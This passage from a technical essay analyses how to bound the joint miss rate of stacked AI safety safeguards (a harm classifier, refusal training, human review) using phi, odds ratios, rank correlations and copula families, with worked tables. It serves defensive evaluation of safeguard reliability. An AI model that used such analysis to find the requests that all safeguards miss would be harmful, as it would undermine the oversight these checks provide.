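How informative that limit is depends on the miss rates. If the safeguards miss 5% and 10% of requests independently, we would expect 10 joint misses in 2,000 requests, so a count of zero would be strong evidence that each safeguard tends to catch what the other misses. With miss rates of 1% each, the expected number is only 0.2, so a count of zero is likely even under independence. The limit of 0.15% is then 15 times the product of the miss rates, and phi could still be as high as 0.14. Lowering the limit to the product, 0.01%, would take about 30,000 requests without a joint miss.

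### Carrying phi over to better safeguards

Joint failures become harder to measure as safeguards improve, so a deployer may want to measure phi where failures are common and reuse it where they are rare. Suppose a test found miss rates of 5% and 10% and a joint failure rate of 1.2%. The deployer then improves both safeguards until each misses 1%, and wants to estimate the new joint failure rate without another test. The old test is useful only if some property of the dependence stayed the same, and phi is just one candidate.

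Another is the odds ratio. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The odds ratio here is the odds that refusal training misses a request when the classifier has missed it, divided by the odds when the classifier has stopped it. The percentages in the old test's two-by-two table give (1.2 × 86.2) / (3.8 × 8.8), or about 3.1.

A third candidate comes from a model in which each safeguard has a hidden, normally distributed score and misses a request when that score falls below a cut-off. The hidden scores have a fixed correlation, called the latent correlation. Palaisti (2026), in *Portfolio-Size Constraints on Default Correlation*, gives the formula linking the latent correlation to phi and notes that phi can change with the failure probability while the latent correlation stays constant. A latent correlation of about 0.29 reproduces the old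 test.

| What stays the same | Value in the old test | Joint failure rate at 1% each |
|---|---|---|
| Joint rate divided by the product of the miss rates | 2.4 | 0.02% |
| Odds ratio | 3.1 | 0.03% |
| Latent correlation | 0.29 | 0.05% |
| Phi | 0.11 | 0.12% |
| Phi as a share of its maximum | 0.16 | 0.16% |
| Share of classifier misses that refusal training also misses | 24% | 0.24% |

All six rows match the old data exactly, yet the highest prediction is ten times the lowest. The phi and odds-ratio predictions alone differ by a factor of about four. More requests of the old kind wouldn't show which prediction is right, because the rows rest on different assumptions about how the dependence changes as the safeguards improve.

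Medical researchers face a similar choice when they apply a treatment effect from one group of patients to another with a different underlying risk, and they have argued about it for years. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) documents the dispute. Some researchers think a constant odds ratio is more plausible when the outcome is common, while others think the risk ratio carries over better between groups, especially when the outcome is rare.

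One argument for the odds ratio is that it can take any positive value whatever the underlying risk, so holding it constant never produces an impossible probability. Phi lacks this property, as its attainable range shows. Wang (2022), in *On the homogeneity of measures for binary associations*, replies that this property comes from how people choose to write down the probabilities and isn't evidence that the odds ratio stays constant. Wang constructs an artificial substitute for the underlying risk under which the risk ratio can take any value and the odds ratio can't, so the same argument would favour the risk ratio. Wang's reply is sound, because showing that the odds ratio could be constant across all miss rates doesn't show that it is.

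Another drawback of the odds ratio is that its value for a whole population can lie outside the range of its values in the subgroups, as *On Modeling and Estimation for the Relative Risk and Risk Difference* (2015) explains. Suppose harmful requests come in two equally common kinds, and the classifier misses the same share of each. For the first kind, refusal training misses 50% of what the classifier misses and 10% of what the classifier stops. For the second kind, the figures are 90% and 50%. The odds ratio is 9 for each kind but 5.4 for the two combined. A change in the mix of requests could therefore change the overall odds ratio even if the odds ratio within each kind stayed constant.

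Evidence about phi is mixed. *Default Correlation* (Zhou, 1997) models firms that default when their value falls to a threshold. Sound firms start far above it, so even if one defaults after a general decline, the other probably still has a long way to fall. Phi is therefore lower for sounder firms over typical periods, which matches historical default records. In Zhou's example, two loans each have a 1% chance of default and the phi between them is 0.10, so both default with probability 0.11%. If each loan's chance of default rises to 2%, the joint probability becomes 0.24% if phi stays the same and 0.53% if phi rises to 0.25.

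If safeguards behaved like Zhou's firms, using a phi measured on weak safeguards would overstate the joint failure rate of strong ones, which is the safer direction for an error. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate language models have more strongly correlated errors. It mainly measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. This measure differs from phi and doesn't carry over directly to safeguards, because a safeguard has only one way to miss a request. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that dependence weakens as models improve.

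An account of how the safeguards improved could justify holding one of these measures fixed. In *The Reliability of Diverse Systems*, Popov and Strigini (2001) criticise an earlier argument about software for treating convenient measures as "physical invariants" without a causal model behind them. Their own model starts with a list of possible faults. Each fault has some chance of ending up in a program, where it causes failure on a particular set of inputs. Two development teams make their mistakes independently.

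The model shows why the route to improvement matters. Suppose there are ten possible blind spots, each covering a separate 1% of requests, and each safeguard has a 50% chance of having any one of them. On average, a safeguard misses 5% of requests and a pair jointly misses 2.5%. There are two ways to reduce the average miss rate to 1%:

- Better development cuts the chance of each blind spot from 50% to 10%. The average joint failure rate falls to 0.1%.
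- The blind spots remain as likely as before, but each shrinks to 0.2% of requests. The average joint failure rate falls only to 0.5%.

Better development leaves the joint rate at ten times the product of the miss rates. Shrinking the blind spots changes that multiple, but the second safeguard still misses half of what the first misses, and phi (calculated from the averages) rises only from 0.47 to 0.49. The odds ratio changes in both cases. An analyst who wants to reuse phi would need some reason to think that the improvement came from shrinking the blind spots.

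The old joint failure rate gives a firm upper bound if an operator only tightens the cut-offs on two scores and leaves the scores themselves unchanged. Every request that gets past the stricter cut-offs would also have got past the looser ones, so the joint failure rate can't exceed its old value of 1.2%, or 1.8% allowing for sampling error. At new miss rates of 3% and 5%, that improves on the Fréchet bound of 3%. At 1% each it adds nothing, because the miss rates already limit the joint rate to 1%. Palaisti applies the same logic to loans, since a borrower who has defaulted within one year has also defaulted within five, and finds that it still leaves a range of possible latent correlations for any finite group of borrowers. The bound may not hold after a safeguard is retrained, because the new model may miss requests that the old one stopped.

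### Three safeguards

Even exact values of phi for every pair of safeguards don't determine how often three safeguards all miss. *A subcopula characterization of dependence for the Multivariate Bernoulli Distribution* (2024) gives 2ⁿ − 1 as the number of values needed to describe n yes-or-no events completely. Three safeguards need seven: the miss rate of each safeguard, the rate at which each pair misses together, and the rate at which all three miss. The seven-part stack that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested needs 127, and the miss rates and pairwise correlations supply only 28 of them.

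The triple rate still can't exceed the smallest pairwise rate, but it may also have a lower limit above zero. In the running example, the classifier misses 50 out of 1,000 requests. If phi is 0.3 for every pair, refusal training also misses about 25 of those 50, and the reviewer misses about 36 of them. Since 25 and 36 add up to 61, which is 11 more than 50, at least about 11 requests must get past all three.

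| Phi for every pair | Lowest triple failure rate | Highest triple failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.2% |
| 0.3 | 1.1% | 2.5% |

If the deployer's target is 1%, a phi of 0 for every pair shows that the stack meets it, and a phi of 0.3 shows that it doesn't. With a phi of 0.1, the stack could either meet the target or miss it.

*Characterization of multivariate Bernoulli distributions with given margins* (Fontana and Semeraro, 2017) shows how to search all the distributions that share the same miss rates and pairwise correlations. These distributions generally differ in how often three or more misses occur together. The search uses linear programming, which finds the largest or smallest value of a quantity under linear constraints. The same method gives the limits for larger stacks.

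Using the AND gate twice doesn't avoid the problem. An analyst could combine the classifier with refusal training, then combine the result with human review. The second step requires a new quantity, the correlation between the reviewer's misses and the requests that the other two both miss. Reusing the pairwise value of 0.1 gives a triple failure rate of 0.66%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 1.2%.

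Estimating the missing correlation would require counting triple failures, and that count is enough to bound the triple rate without the correlation. If 5 of 2,000 requests got past all three safeguards, the estimated triple rate would be 0.25%, with an exact 95% interval of about 0.08% to 0.58%.

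## What does a rank correlation between safeguard scores add?

Joint misses are rare, so counting them takes many harmful requests. A rank correlation needs far less data, because every request contributes to it, including those that both safeguards stop. A few hundred requests are usually enough to estimate it to within about 0.1. But when safeguards miss few requests, almost any rank correlation is compatible with both ends of the Fréchet range, so the estimate barely narrows the bounds on joint failure.

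### Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau

Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau both compare how two safeguards rank the same requests. Spearman's rho is the ordinary correlation between a request's positions in the two rankings, U and V. Kendall's tau is the share of request pairs that both safeguards put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Each measure is 1 when the rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 when the scores are independent.

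Suppose the classifier ranks four requests A, B, C, D and refusal training ranks them B, A, C, D. The two rankings put five of the six pairs in the same order and one in the opposite order, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Rho is 0.8. A safeguard that returns only a verdict doesn't rank requests this way, so neither measure is much use for it.

Nelsen's *Properties and applications of copulas* shows that both measures depend only on the copula. It also shows that if one copula is at least as high as another at every pair of cut-offs, its rho and tau are at least as high too. The bounds below use that property.

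### Bounds from Kendall's tau

Roger Nelsen and three co-authors worked out the bounds for a known tau or rho in 2001. Tankov (2010), in *Improved Frechet bounds and model-free pricing of multi-asset options*, generalised their result to any measure that never falls when the copula rises. For each possible joint failure rate x, he finds the lowest and highest tau that x allows, then keeps the values of x for which the known tau lies between them.

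The first step needs the smallest and largest copulas with C(p, q) = x. Write z⁺ for z when z is positive and for 0 otherwise. The two copulas are:

smallest: max(0, u + v − 1, x − (p − u)⁺ − (q − v)⁺)

largest: min(u, v, x + (u − p)⁺ + (v − q)⁺)

If an operator loosens one cut-off so that the safeguard misses an extra 1% of requests, the joint failure rate can rise by at most 1 percentage point. Tightening it by the same amount can lower the joint rate by at most 1 point. These limits keep every copula through the fixed point between the two bounding copulas, so its tau lies between theirs.

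For tau, a count of pairs gives the two values directly. Take one request that both safeguards miss and another that both stop. Both safeguards score the first lower, so they must agree on the order. Such pairs make up a share 2x(1 − p − q + x) of all pairs. In the smallest copula, the safeguards disagree about every other pair. Since tau is twice the share of agreements minus 1:

lowest tau = 4x(1 − p − q + x) − 1

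Now take one request that only the first safeguard misses and another that only the second misses. The safeguards must disagree about their order. In the largest copula they agree about everything else, so:

highest tau = 1 − 4(p − x)(q − x)

Both expressions rise with x. Solving each for x, and keeping the Fréchet bounds, gives the range for a known tau:

highest x = min(p, q, ½[(p + q − 1) + √((p + q − 1)² + 1 + tau)])

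lowest x = max(0, p + q − 1, ½[(p + q) − √((p − q)² + 1 − tau)])

For the classifier and refusal training, with miss rates of 5% and 10%, the results are as follows.

| Kendall's tau | Lowest joint failure rate | Highest joint failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| −0.95 | 0 | 1.4% |
| −0.90 | 0 | 2.8% |
| −0.82 to 0.98 | 0 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 1.9% | 5% |

Any tau from −0.82 to 0.98 leaves the range for joint failure the same as the one given by the miss rates alone. The worst case falls below the deployer's 1% target only if tau is about −0.97 or lower, which means that refusal training ranks harmful requests in almost exactly the reverse of the classifier's order. That is unlikely for two safeguards that are both meant to detect harm.

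Total overlap can occur even when tau is −0.82. Suppose that, out of 1,000 requests, both safeguards miss the same 50 and both stop 900. The other 50 get past only refusal training, which gives them its lowest scores, while the classifier gives them its highest. Within each of these three groups, the safeguards rank the requests in opposite orders. They then agree only on the order of pairs that combine a joint miss with a joint stop. Those pairs are 9% of the total, so tau is 2 × 0.09 − 1 = −0.82.

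A tau of zero or more never lowers the upper bound, whatever the miss rates. If p is the smaller miss rate and q the larger, total overlap is possible whenever tau is at least 4p(1 − q) − 1. Because q is at least p, this threshold is at most 4p(1 − p) − 1, which is never above zero because p(1 − p) is never more than a quarter. *Relation between Blomqvist's beta and other measures of concordance of copulas* (Kokol Bukovšek, Košir and colleagues, 2019) reports the same result for cut-offs at the medians, where each safeguard misses half the requests and the threshold is zero.

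A positive tau can raise the lower bound, but only if it exceeds 1 − 4pq. That threshold is zero when both miss rates are 50%, so any positive tau raises the bound in that case. The threshold is 0.98 for the classifier and refusal training, and 0.9996 for two safeguards that each miss 1%. Even when tau exceeds the threshold, the deployer learns only that the lowest possible joint failure rate is higher than it seemed.

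An analyst usually has a range for tau instead of an exact value. Both bounds rise with tau, so the analyst only needs to check the ends of the range, as with the correlated AND gate. If tau is between −0.95 and −0.90, the joint failure rate can be as high as 2.8%. If tau is between 0.2 and 0.5, the joint failure rate can still be anywhere from 0 to 5%.

### Bounds from Spearman's rho

The same method works for rho, although the equations are cubic. Kokol Bukovšek and colleagues give the rho of the smallest and largest copulas through a point, which in the notation used here becomes:

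lowest rho = 6x(1 − p − q + x)(1 − p − q + 2x) − 1

highest rho = 1 − 6(p + q − 2x)(p − x)(q − x)

Setting x to the smaller miss rate in the first line gives the lowest rho at which total overlap is possible, and setting x to 0 in the second line gives the highest rho at which zero overlap is possible.

| Pair | Total overlap possible if tau is at least | Total overlap possible if rho is at least | No overlap possible if tau is at most | No overlap possible if rho is at most |
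|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier and refusal training | −0.82 | −0.74 | 0.98 | 0.9955 |
| Classifier and human review | −0.84 | −0.80 | 0.96 | 0.985 |
| Refusal training and human review | −0.68 | −0.57 | 0.92 | 0.964 |

So if either measure comes out anywhere between −0.57 and 0.92, it changes nothing for any pair in the running example.

Rho can narrow the bounds on joint failure more than tau can when failures are common. If both safeguards have miss rate p, their failures can overlap completely whenever rho is at least 6p(1 − p) − 1. If p is at most 50%, their failures can also have no overlap whenever rho is at most 1 − 12p³.

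| Miss rate of each safeguard | Lowest rho with total overlap | Highest rho with no overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.94 | 0.99999 |
| 10% | −0.46 | 0.988 |
| 20% | −0.04 | 0.904 |
| 50% | 0.50 | −0.50 |

The first threshold reaches zero at a miss rate of about 21%. Above that rate, even a small positive rho lowers the worst case. For example, if each safeguard misses half of the harmful requests and rho is 0, they jointly miss at most 43.7% instead of 50%. But at miss rates that high, the weakness of each safeguard is a more urgent problem for the deployer than the dependence between them.

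Spearman's footrule, another measure of rank agreement, does not help either. *Spearman's footrule and Gini's gamma* (Kokol Bukovšek, Košir and colleagues, 2020) applies the same method to the footrule, which depends on the average distance between a request's positions in the two rankings. It runs from −0.5 to 1 and is 0 under independence. For two safeguards that each miss 10%, total overlap is possible at any footrule from −0.23 upward, and that threshold also reaches zero at a miss rate of about 21%.

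Tankov noticed the same weakness in finance. He considered a trader who has a strong view about the correlation between two assets' returns and wants to bound the price of an option on both. The bounds were most useful when the correlation was extreme and added little when it was close to 0. Ferson and colleagues found more generally that a correlation coefficient gives rather little information about how two quantities are related unless the analyst also knows the form of the dependence.

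### Sharing every miss with almost no correlation

The arrangements behind these bounds are contrived, since no one would expect two safeguards to rank requests in opposite orders. To see whether ruling them out makes a small rho useful again, suppose that the scores have positive quadrant dependence, so the joint failure rate is never below the product of the miss rates.

Suppose two safeguards miss exactly the same 1% of requests. Their scores are independent within that 1% and within the other 99%. The relationship between the scores is not reversed anywhere, and the condition holds at every pair of cut-offs. The joint failure rate is 1%, which is the highest possible with these miss rates and 100 times their product.

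*On the exact region determined by Spearman's rho and Spearman's footrule* (2022) gives a formula for such cases. It applies when both rankings divide into the same consecutive blocks of requests:

rho = 1 − the sum over blocks of (block's share of requests)³ × (1 − rho within the block)

Here rho within each block is 0, so the overall rho is 1 − p³ − (1 − p)³ = 3p(1 − p), or about 0.03 at a miss rate of 1%. (If each block is reversed, with a rho of −1, the formula gives the threshold for total overlap found above.) Tau is 2p(1 − p), or about 0.02. Most people would take either figure to mean that the safeguards are nearly independent.

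The failure correlation, phi, is 1 in this example because the two safeguards fail on exactly the same requests. An analyst who used the rho of 0.03 as phi in the formula for the joint failure rate would get about 0.04%, which is too low by a factor of 25.

Rho does not capture the overlap because, like the covariance in Hoeffding's identity, it averages over all cut-offs. In the formula Nelsen gives, rho is 12 times the average gap between C(u, v) and uv over the whole square of cut-off pairs. Pairs with both cut-offs at or below 10% make up 1% of that square, and the gap there is small even under perfect dependence, so they contribute at most 0.004 to rho. Tau has the same problem. In the arrangement of 1,000 requests described above, 81% of all pairs contain two requests that both safeguards stop, and the order of those two requests has no effect on joint failure.

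Under positive quadrant dependence, a very small rho can be informative. The gap between the copula and uv is never negative, so if its average is zero, it must be zero everywhere. A rho of exactly 0 would therefore prove independence. To rule out total overlap, rho must be below the smallest value compatible with both total overlap and positive quadrant dependence. The lowest copula that satisfies both conditions is, at each pair of cut-offs, the larger of uv and the smallest copula through the fixed point. With miss rates of 1%, its rho is about 0.0025. Showing that rho is lower than that would take more than 400,000 requests, even if the scores were independent. By the 3/n rule, about 300 requests without a joint miss would rule out total overlap.

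The block formula also shows why rho should be computed on harmful requests alone. Testers often have a set that mixes harmful and harmless requests. Suppose each safeguard scores nearly all the harmful ones above nearly all the harmless ones, but the two scores are independent within each kind. If the kinds are equally common, rho is about 1 − 2 × 0.5³, or 0.75, on the mixed set, but 0 on the harmful requests alone. The higher figure reflects only that both safeguards can tell harmful from harmless requests, not whether they miss the same harmful ones.

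Insurance supervisors take a similar view of correlations. Lux and Papapantoleon (2016), in *Model-free bounds on Value-at-Risk using extreme value information and statistical distances*, note that supervisors know a wrong copula may do far more damage than wrong correlations, although many rules have firms consider only uncertainty about the correlations.

### A count at other cut-offs

A single count of joint misses can narrow the range of possible joint miss rates at cut-offs where nobody has counted. The largest copula through the known point gives an upper bound at all other cut-offs, and the smallest gives a lower bound. The earlier cap, which runs from looser cut-offs to stricter ones, is a special case of this upper bound, which also applies when an operator tightens one cut-off and loosens the other.

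Sampling error aside, the earlier test found a joint failure rate of 1.2% at miss rates of 5% and 10%. The operator then changes the cut-offs but not the scores.

| New miss rates | Fréchet bounds | Bounds using the old count |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% and 9.5% | 0 to 4.5% | 0.2% to 1.2% |
| 3% and 11% | 0 to 3% | 0 to 2.2% |
| 6% and 11% | 0 to 6% | 1.2% to 3.2% |

In the second row, the looser refusal cut-off can raise the joint miss rate from the original 1.2% by at most 1 percentage point. A rank correlation of 0.4 from the same test would not change any of the three Fréchet ranges.

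Tankov's example is an option that pays out if two companies' bonds have both defaulted by a given date. Its price gives the probability that both default by that date, which is one value of the copula. If defaults are independent, the default rates he assumes give a 14.9% probability that both bonds default within two years. The probability that both default within one year therefore can't exceed 14.9%, whereas the bound from each bond's one-year default probability alone is 18.1%. If prices are available for several dates, each gives a bound, and a trader can use the tightest.

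*Bounds on Capital Requirements For Bivariate Risk with Given Marginals* (Bernard, Liu and colleagues, 2013) applies Tankov's result to an insurer that has seen many normal years but few catastrophes. The paper assumes the insurer knows how losses on two lines of business are related only when each loss is within the middle 90% of its range. Safeguard data can be similar, with many middling scores and few extreme ones. Suppose two safeguards' scores look independent throughout that middle region, whose lower corner is at miss rates of 5% each. The joint failure rate at that corner is 0.25%, so the joint rate at miss rates of 1% each can be no higher than 0.25%. This cap is a quarter of the Fréchet bound but still 25 times the product of the miss rates. It depends only on the joint rate at the corner. If the two rankings had matched perfectly across the middle region, that rate would have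 been 5% and the cap would have added nothing.

These bounds help when the records contain only verdicts. A tester who kept both scores for every request can recount the joint misses at the new cut-offs and doesn't need the bounds.

### Three safeguards

*Improved Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds on d-copulas and applications in model-free finance* (Lux and Papapantoleon, 2016) extends these methods to more than two quantities and includes a rule for combining what is known about pairs. The rule's upper bound is the cap already used with phi. In the running example, if tau is zero or more for every pair, each pair's upper bound is still the smaller of its two miss rates, so the worst case for all three safeguards stays at 5%.

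The lower bound for all three safeguards is even harder to raise, because a pair's joint failure rate raises it only if that rate exceeds the third safeguard's catch rate. The reviewer stops 80% of requests, so more than 80% would have to get past both the classifier and refusal training for the rule to give a lower bound above zero.

The shared-block example extends to three safeguards that all miss the same 1% of requests, with scores that are independent within that block and within the rest. Rho is about 0.03 for every pair, yet 1% of requests get past all three, which is 10,000 times the product of their miss rates.

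With two safeguards and a known tau, some possible joint distribution of scores attains each bound. For three or more safeguards, Lux and Papapantoleon show that the bounding functions are generally quasi-copulas, which resemble copulas but can assign negative probability to some regions, as no distribution of real scores can. The bounds are still valid but may be wider than necessary.

Taking the pairs one at a time can also waste information. For any two requests, at least two of the three safeguards must agree on the order, so the three taus add up to at least −1. When one request gets past all three safeguards and all three stop the other, every pair agrees, which pushes the sum higher. If s is the share of requests that all three stop, and x is now the share that all three miss:

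sum of the three taus ≥ −1 + 8xs

Suppose tau is −0.3 for every pair in the running example. No single pair's tau is low enough to bring the worst case below 5%, but the three add up to −0.9, so xs can't exceed 0.0125. Since the miss rates add up to 35%, s is at least 65% + 2x, and x is therefore at most about 1.8%. Mild disagreement in every pair can lower the worst case for three safeguards even when it wouldn't for two. However, −0.3 is close to −1/3, the lowest tau that all three pairs can share, and a worst case of 1.8% is still above the deployer's target.

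## What does assuming a copula family add?

A rank correlation barely narrows the range of joint failure rates because many copulas share the same tau. An analyst can rule out nearly all of them by assuming a copula family, which is a formula for C with one adjustable parameter. Tau then fixes the parameter, and the formula gives a single joint failure rate for any pair of miss rates. All of this narrowing comes from the assumed formula, since the analyst has learned nothing new about joint failures.

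Analysts use four copula families especially often. Ferson and colleagues give formulas for three of them, and Lebedev's *On the Interrelation between Dependence Coefficients of Extreme Value Copulas* (2018) gives the formula for the fourth, the Gumbel.

| Family | C(u, v) | Parameter for a given tau |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Φᵣ(Φ⁻¹(u), Φ⁻¹(v)) | r = sin(π × tau / 2) |
| Clayton | (u^(−θ) + v^(−θ) − 1)^(−1/θ) | θ = 2 × tau / (1 − tau) |
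| Gumbel | exp(−[(−ln u)^θ + (−ln v)^θ]^(1/θ)) | θ = 1 / (1 − tau) |
| Frank | −(1/θ) × ln[1 + (e^(−θu) − 1)(e^(−θv) − 1) / (e^(−θ) − 1)] | no simple formula; solve numerically |

In the first row, Φ⁻¹(u) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability u, and Φᵣ is the probability that two such variables with correlation r both fall below given values. This row uses the earlier model with hidden normal scores, whose latent correlation is r.

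### Four answers from one tau

Suppose a test on harmful requests gives a Kendall's tau of 1/3 between two safeguards, and each misses 1% of such requests. The Clayton parameter is then 1, so the joint failure rate is 1 / (100 + 100 − 1), or about 0.50%. The Gumbel parameter is 1.5, which gives a joint failure rate of 0.01 raised to the power 1.587, or about 0.07%. The Gaussian parameter is 0.5 and the Frank parameter is about 3.31. The table also covers the running example, using the three-way version of each family for all three safeguards, with a tau of 1/3 for every pair.

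| Assumption | Two safeguards, 1% each | Classifier and refusal training, 5% and 10% | All three, 5%, 10% and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| Frank | 0.03% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| Gumbel | 0.07% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Gaussian | 0.13% | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| Clayton | 0.50% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Total overlap | 1% | 5% | 5% |

At miss rates of 1%, the Clayton figure is 15 times the Frank figure, although both match the data on tau exactly. Sampling error in tau matters less than the choice of family. If the true tau could be 0.1 higher or lower, the Gaussian figure would range from about 0.07% to 0.21%, a factor of three.

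In the last column, the stack meets a deployer's requirement to get below 1% under Frank or Gumbel, but not under Gaussian or Clayton. A report that gave only the tau and the final figure would omit the choice of copula family, which determines whether the stack passes.

### Tail dependence

The families give fairly similar results when failures are common but diverge as failures become rare. The divergence shows in the chance that the second safeguard misses a request that the first has missed, which is C(u, u) / u when both have miss rate u.

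| Miss rate of each safeguard | Frank | Gumbel | Gaussian | Clayton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 26% | 32% | 53% |
| 1% | 3.3% | 6.7% | 13% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 50% |
| Limit as the miss rate approaches zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

The last row gives each family's lower tail dependence, which is the limiting chance that one score is extremely low given that the other is equally extreme. Low scores are where misses happen. Under a Clayton copula with this tau, a second safeguard catches at most half of what the first misses, however strict the two become. Under the other three families, the share it catches grows as both safeguards become stricter.

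Dependence can matter at the miss rates a deployer has even when the limit is zero. The Gaussian copula has no tail dependence here, yet at a 1% miss rate joint failure is still 13 times as common as under independence. How fast the limit is approached also matters. As the miss rates fall, the joint rate under Frank settles at about 3.4 times their product, whereas under Gumbel and Gaussian that multiple keeps growing.

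Neither tau nor the latent correlation r determines the tail dependence. The Student-t copula adds a parameter for heavier tails to the Gaussian copula but keeps the same relation between tau and r. With r at 0.5 and that parameter at 4, the Student-t copula's lower tail dependence is about 25%, while the Gaussian copula's is zero.

### Which way the scores run

The Gumbel copula has its tail dependence in the upper tail, where it equals 2 − 2^(2/3), or about 41%, for a tau of 1/3. When low scores mean misses, the upper tail contains the requests that both safeguards score as most suspicious, and agreement about those does no harm.

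Many classifiers produce a score that rises with suspicion, which matches the convention used here. But an analyst may instead work with a "probability that the request is safe", or borrow a model from insurance, where the large values are the dangerous ones. Misses then sit at the top of the scale. Lebedev gives the formula for a copula with both scales reversed, known as the survival copula:

reversed C(u, v) = u + v − 1 + C(1 − u, 1 − v)

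Reversing both safeguards' scales leaves tau unchanged, because if the safeguards agreed on the order of two requests before, they still agree afterward. But the joint failure rate can change a great deal.

| Family, with tau = 1/3 | 1% each, as given | 1% each, reversed | 5% and 10%, as given | 5% and 10%, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.03% | 0.03% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Gaussian | 0.13% | 0.13% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
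| Gumbel | 0.07% | 0.42% | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| Clayton | 0.50% | 0.02% | 3.4% | 0.9% |

Frank and Gaussian copulas are symmetric in this respect. Clayton is so asymmetric that it gives both the highest and the lowest figures in the 1% columns, and the highest is 25 times the lowest. To understand what a fitted Clayton copula assumes, the reader therefore needs to know which end of the scale was dangerous.

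### How much data would pick the family?

Choosing a family from the data is difficult because the families differ most where there are the fewest observations. Here is what 1,000 attempts would produce if each safeguard missed 1% of them and tau were 1/3.

| Family | Expected joint misses in 1,000 | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.3 | 72% |
| Gumbel | 0.7 | 51% |
| Gaussian | 1.3 | 27% |
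| Clayton | 5.0 | 0.7% |

A count of zero joint misses would be good evidence against Clayton but would not rule out the other three families. A count of two would do very little to distinguish the families, since there is a 15% chance of at least two joint misses under Gumbel and a 12% chance of at most two under Clayton. With a 5% risk of error either way, it takes roughly 2,000 attempts to tell Gaussian from Clayton by this count, and roughly 25,000 to tell Gaussian from Gumbel.

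By then the analyst has little need to assume a copula family. Two joint misses in 1,000 attempts give an exact 95% interval of about 0.02% to 0.7% for the joint failure rate, without any assumption about the copula. That interval contains the figures from all four families.

Fitting a family to every pair of scores uses much more of the data and can tell the shapes apart with a smaller sample, but it mostly measures how well each formula describes the middle of the range. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) compares Gaussian, Student-t, Gumbel and Clayton copulas as models of how a language model's refusals relate to the errors it would make if forced to answer. The Gaussian fits best on average, which is reasonable support for using it on similar factual questions. However, an average fit gives little weight to rare cases in a corner of the distribution, and the study does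 not model refusals of harmful requests.

Assuming a family is less risky if the analyst fits it to a count of joint misses instead of a tau. In the earlier test, the joint failure rate was 1.2% at miss rates of 5% and 10%. If the analyst chooses each family's parameter to reproduce that rate, then at new miss rates of 1% each, Frank gives about 0.03%, Gumbel and Gaussian about 0.05%, and Clayton about 0.09%. The highest estimate is now three times the lowest, down from 15 times, because all four formulas pass through a known point close to the corner. This still relies on the scores staying the same while the cut-offs move.

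### Taking the worst of several families

A cautious analyst might compute all four figures and report the highest. This is useful only if the highest figure exceeds the target. In that case, a family that fits the data puts the joint rate above the target, so tau and the miss rates don't establish that the target is met. In the running example, Clayton's 3.0% is enough to show this.

The true joint failure rate can still lie above the envelope. Suppose both safeguards miss the same 1% of requests, and their scores follow a Gaussian copula with a tau of 0.32 on the remaining 99%. If the scores are independent within the missed 1%, the overall tau is 1/3, and the joint failure rate is 1%, twice the highest figure in the envelope. This arrangement is plausible because it needs only a small group of requests that defeats both safeguards. Adding more families would widen the envelope, but the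 list would never be complete.

Ferson and colleagues similarly criticize sensitivity studies, in which an analyst varies a correlation coefficient and reports the range of results. Such a study leaves out every kind of dependence that the chosen formula can't produce, so its extreme result isn't necessarily a bound, though some writers treat it as one. They also doubt that any one family will be right for all applications.

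*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses a Gaussian copula to describe the dependence between language models' errors. When every pair of models has the same latent correlation, this is equivalent to giving each model a hidden score that combines a normal factor shared by all models with an independent part. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested such assumptions on the answers of 67 models. On 330 questions from MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, every model got the same 17 wrong (5.2%).

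| Method | Share of questions that all 67 models get wrong |
|---|---|
| Observed | 5.2% (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%) |
| Gaussian, one shared correlation | 2.1% |
| Gaussian, separate correlation for each pair | 2.3% |
| Clayton | 2.6% |

All three predictions fall below the interval, so an envelope over these families would have missed the true rate. The Clayton result is more telling because Chen fitted that copula to the observed rate at which pairs of models fail together, and it had a lower-tail dependence of 0.69. On a harder set of mathematics problems, its prediction was too low by a factor of about six. Chen attributes this to a group of questions that every model gets wrong, which none of these formulas can represent. The method could fail in the same way for safeguards, but the size of the gap doesn't carry over, because wrong answers in mathematics are not safeguard misses and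 67 models are far more than any deployer's stack contains.

Chen also reports that an earlier version of the analysis mistakenly used the average phi, 0.53, in place of the latent correlation, 0.78, which lowered the prediction from 2.1% to 0.16%. In the running example, the same mistake would mean using the earlier test's phi of 0.11 in the Gaussian formula, which would give a joint failure rate of 0.7% instead of 1.2%.

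### One assumption inside a larger calculation

The pressure tank example shows how much one choice of copula family can contribute to a result that looks cautious. Ferson and colleagues kept the component failure probabilities fixed and varied the assumptions about dependence. In their mixed case, the tank fails independently of everything else, the on-switch fails independently of the first relay and the timer, and those last two fail together as often as their probabilities allow. They assume nothing about how the second relay's failures relate to the rest. At one remaining connection, where the pressure switch must fail along with one of the other parts, they assume a Frank copula with a coefficient of 0.15.

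| Assumptions about dependence | Lowest ruptures per 100,000 uses | Highest ruptures per 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| All components independent | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Mixed, with the Frank copula | 3.499 | 3.504 |
| Mixed, without the Frank copula | 3.50 | 13.5 |
| None | 3 | 14 |

The second row gives almost exactly the same answer as independence, although it looks cautious in allowing for unknown dependence and including a positive correlation. Without the Frank copula, the upper end nearly quadruples and comes close to the result with no assumptions, so the other pieces of knowledge lower it very little.

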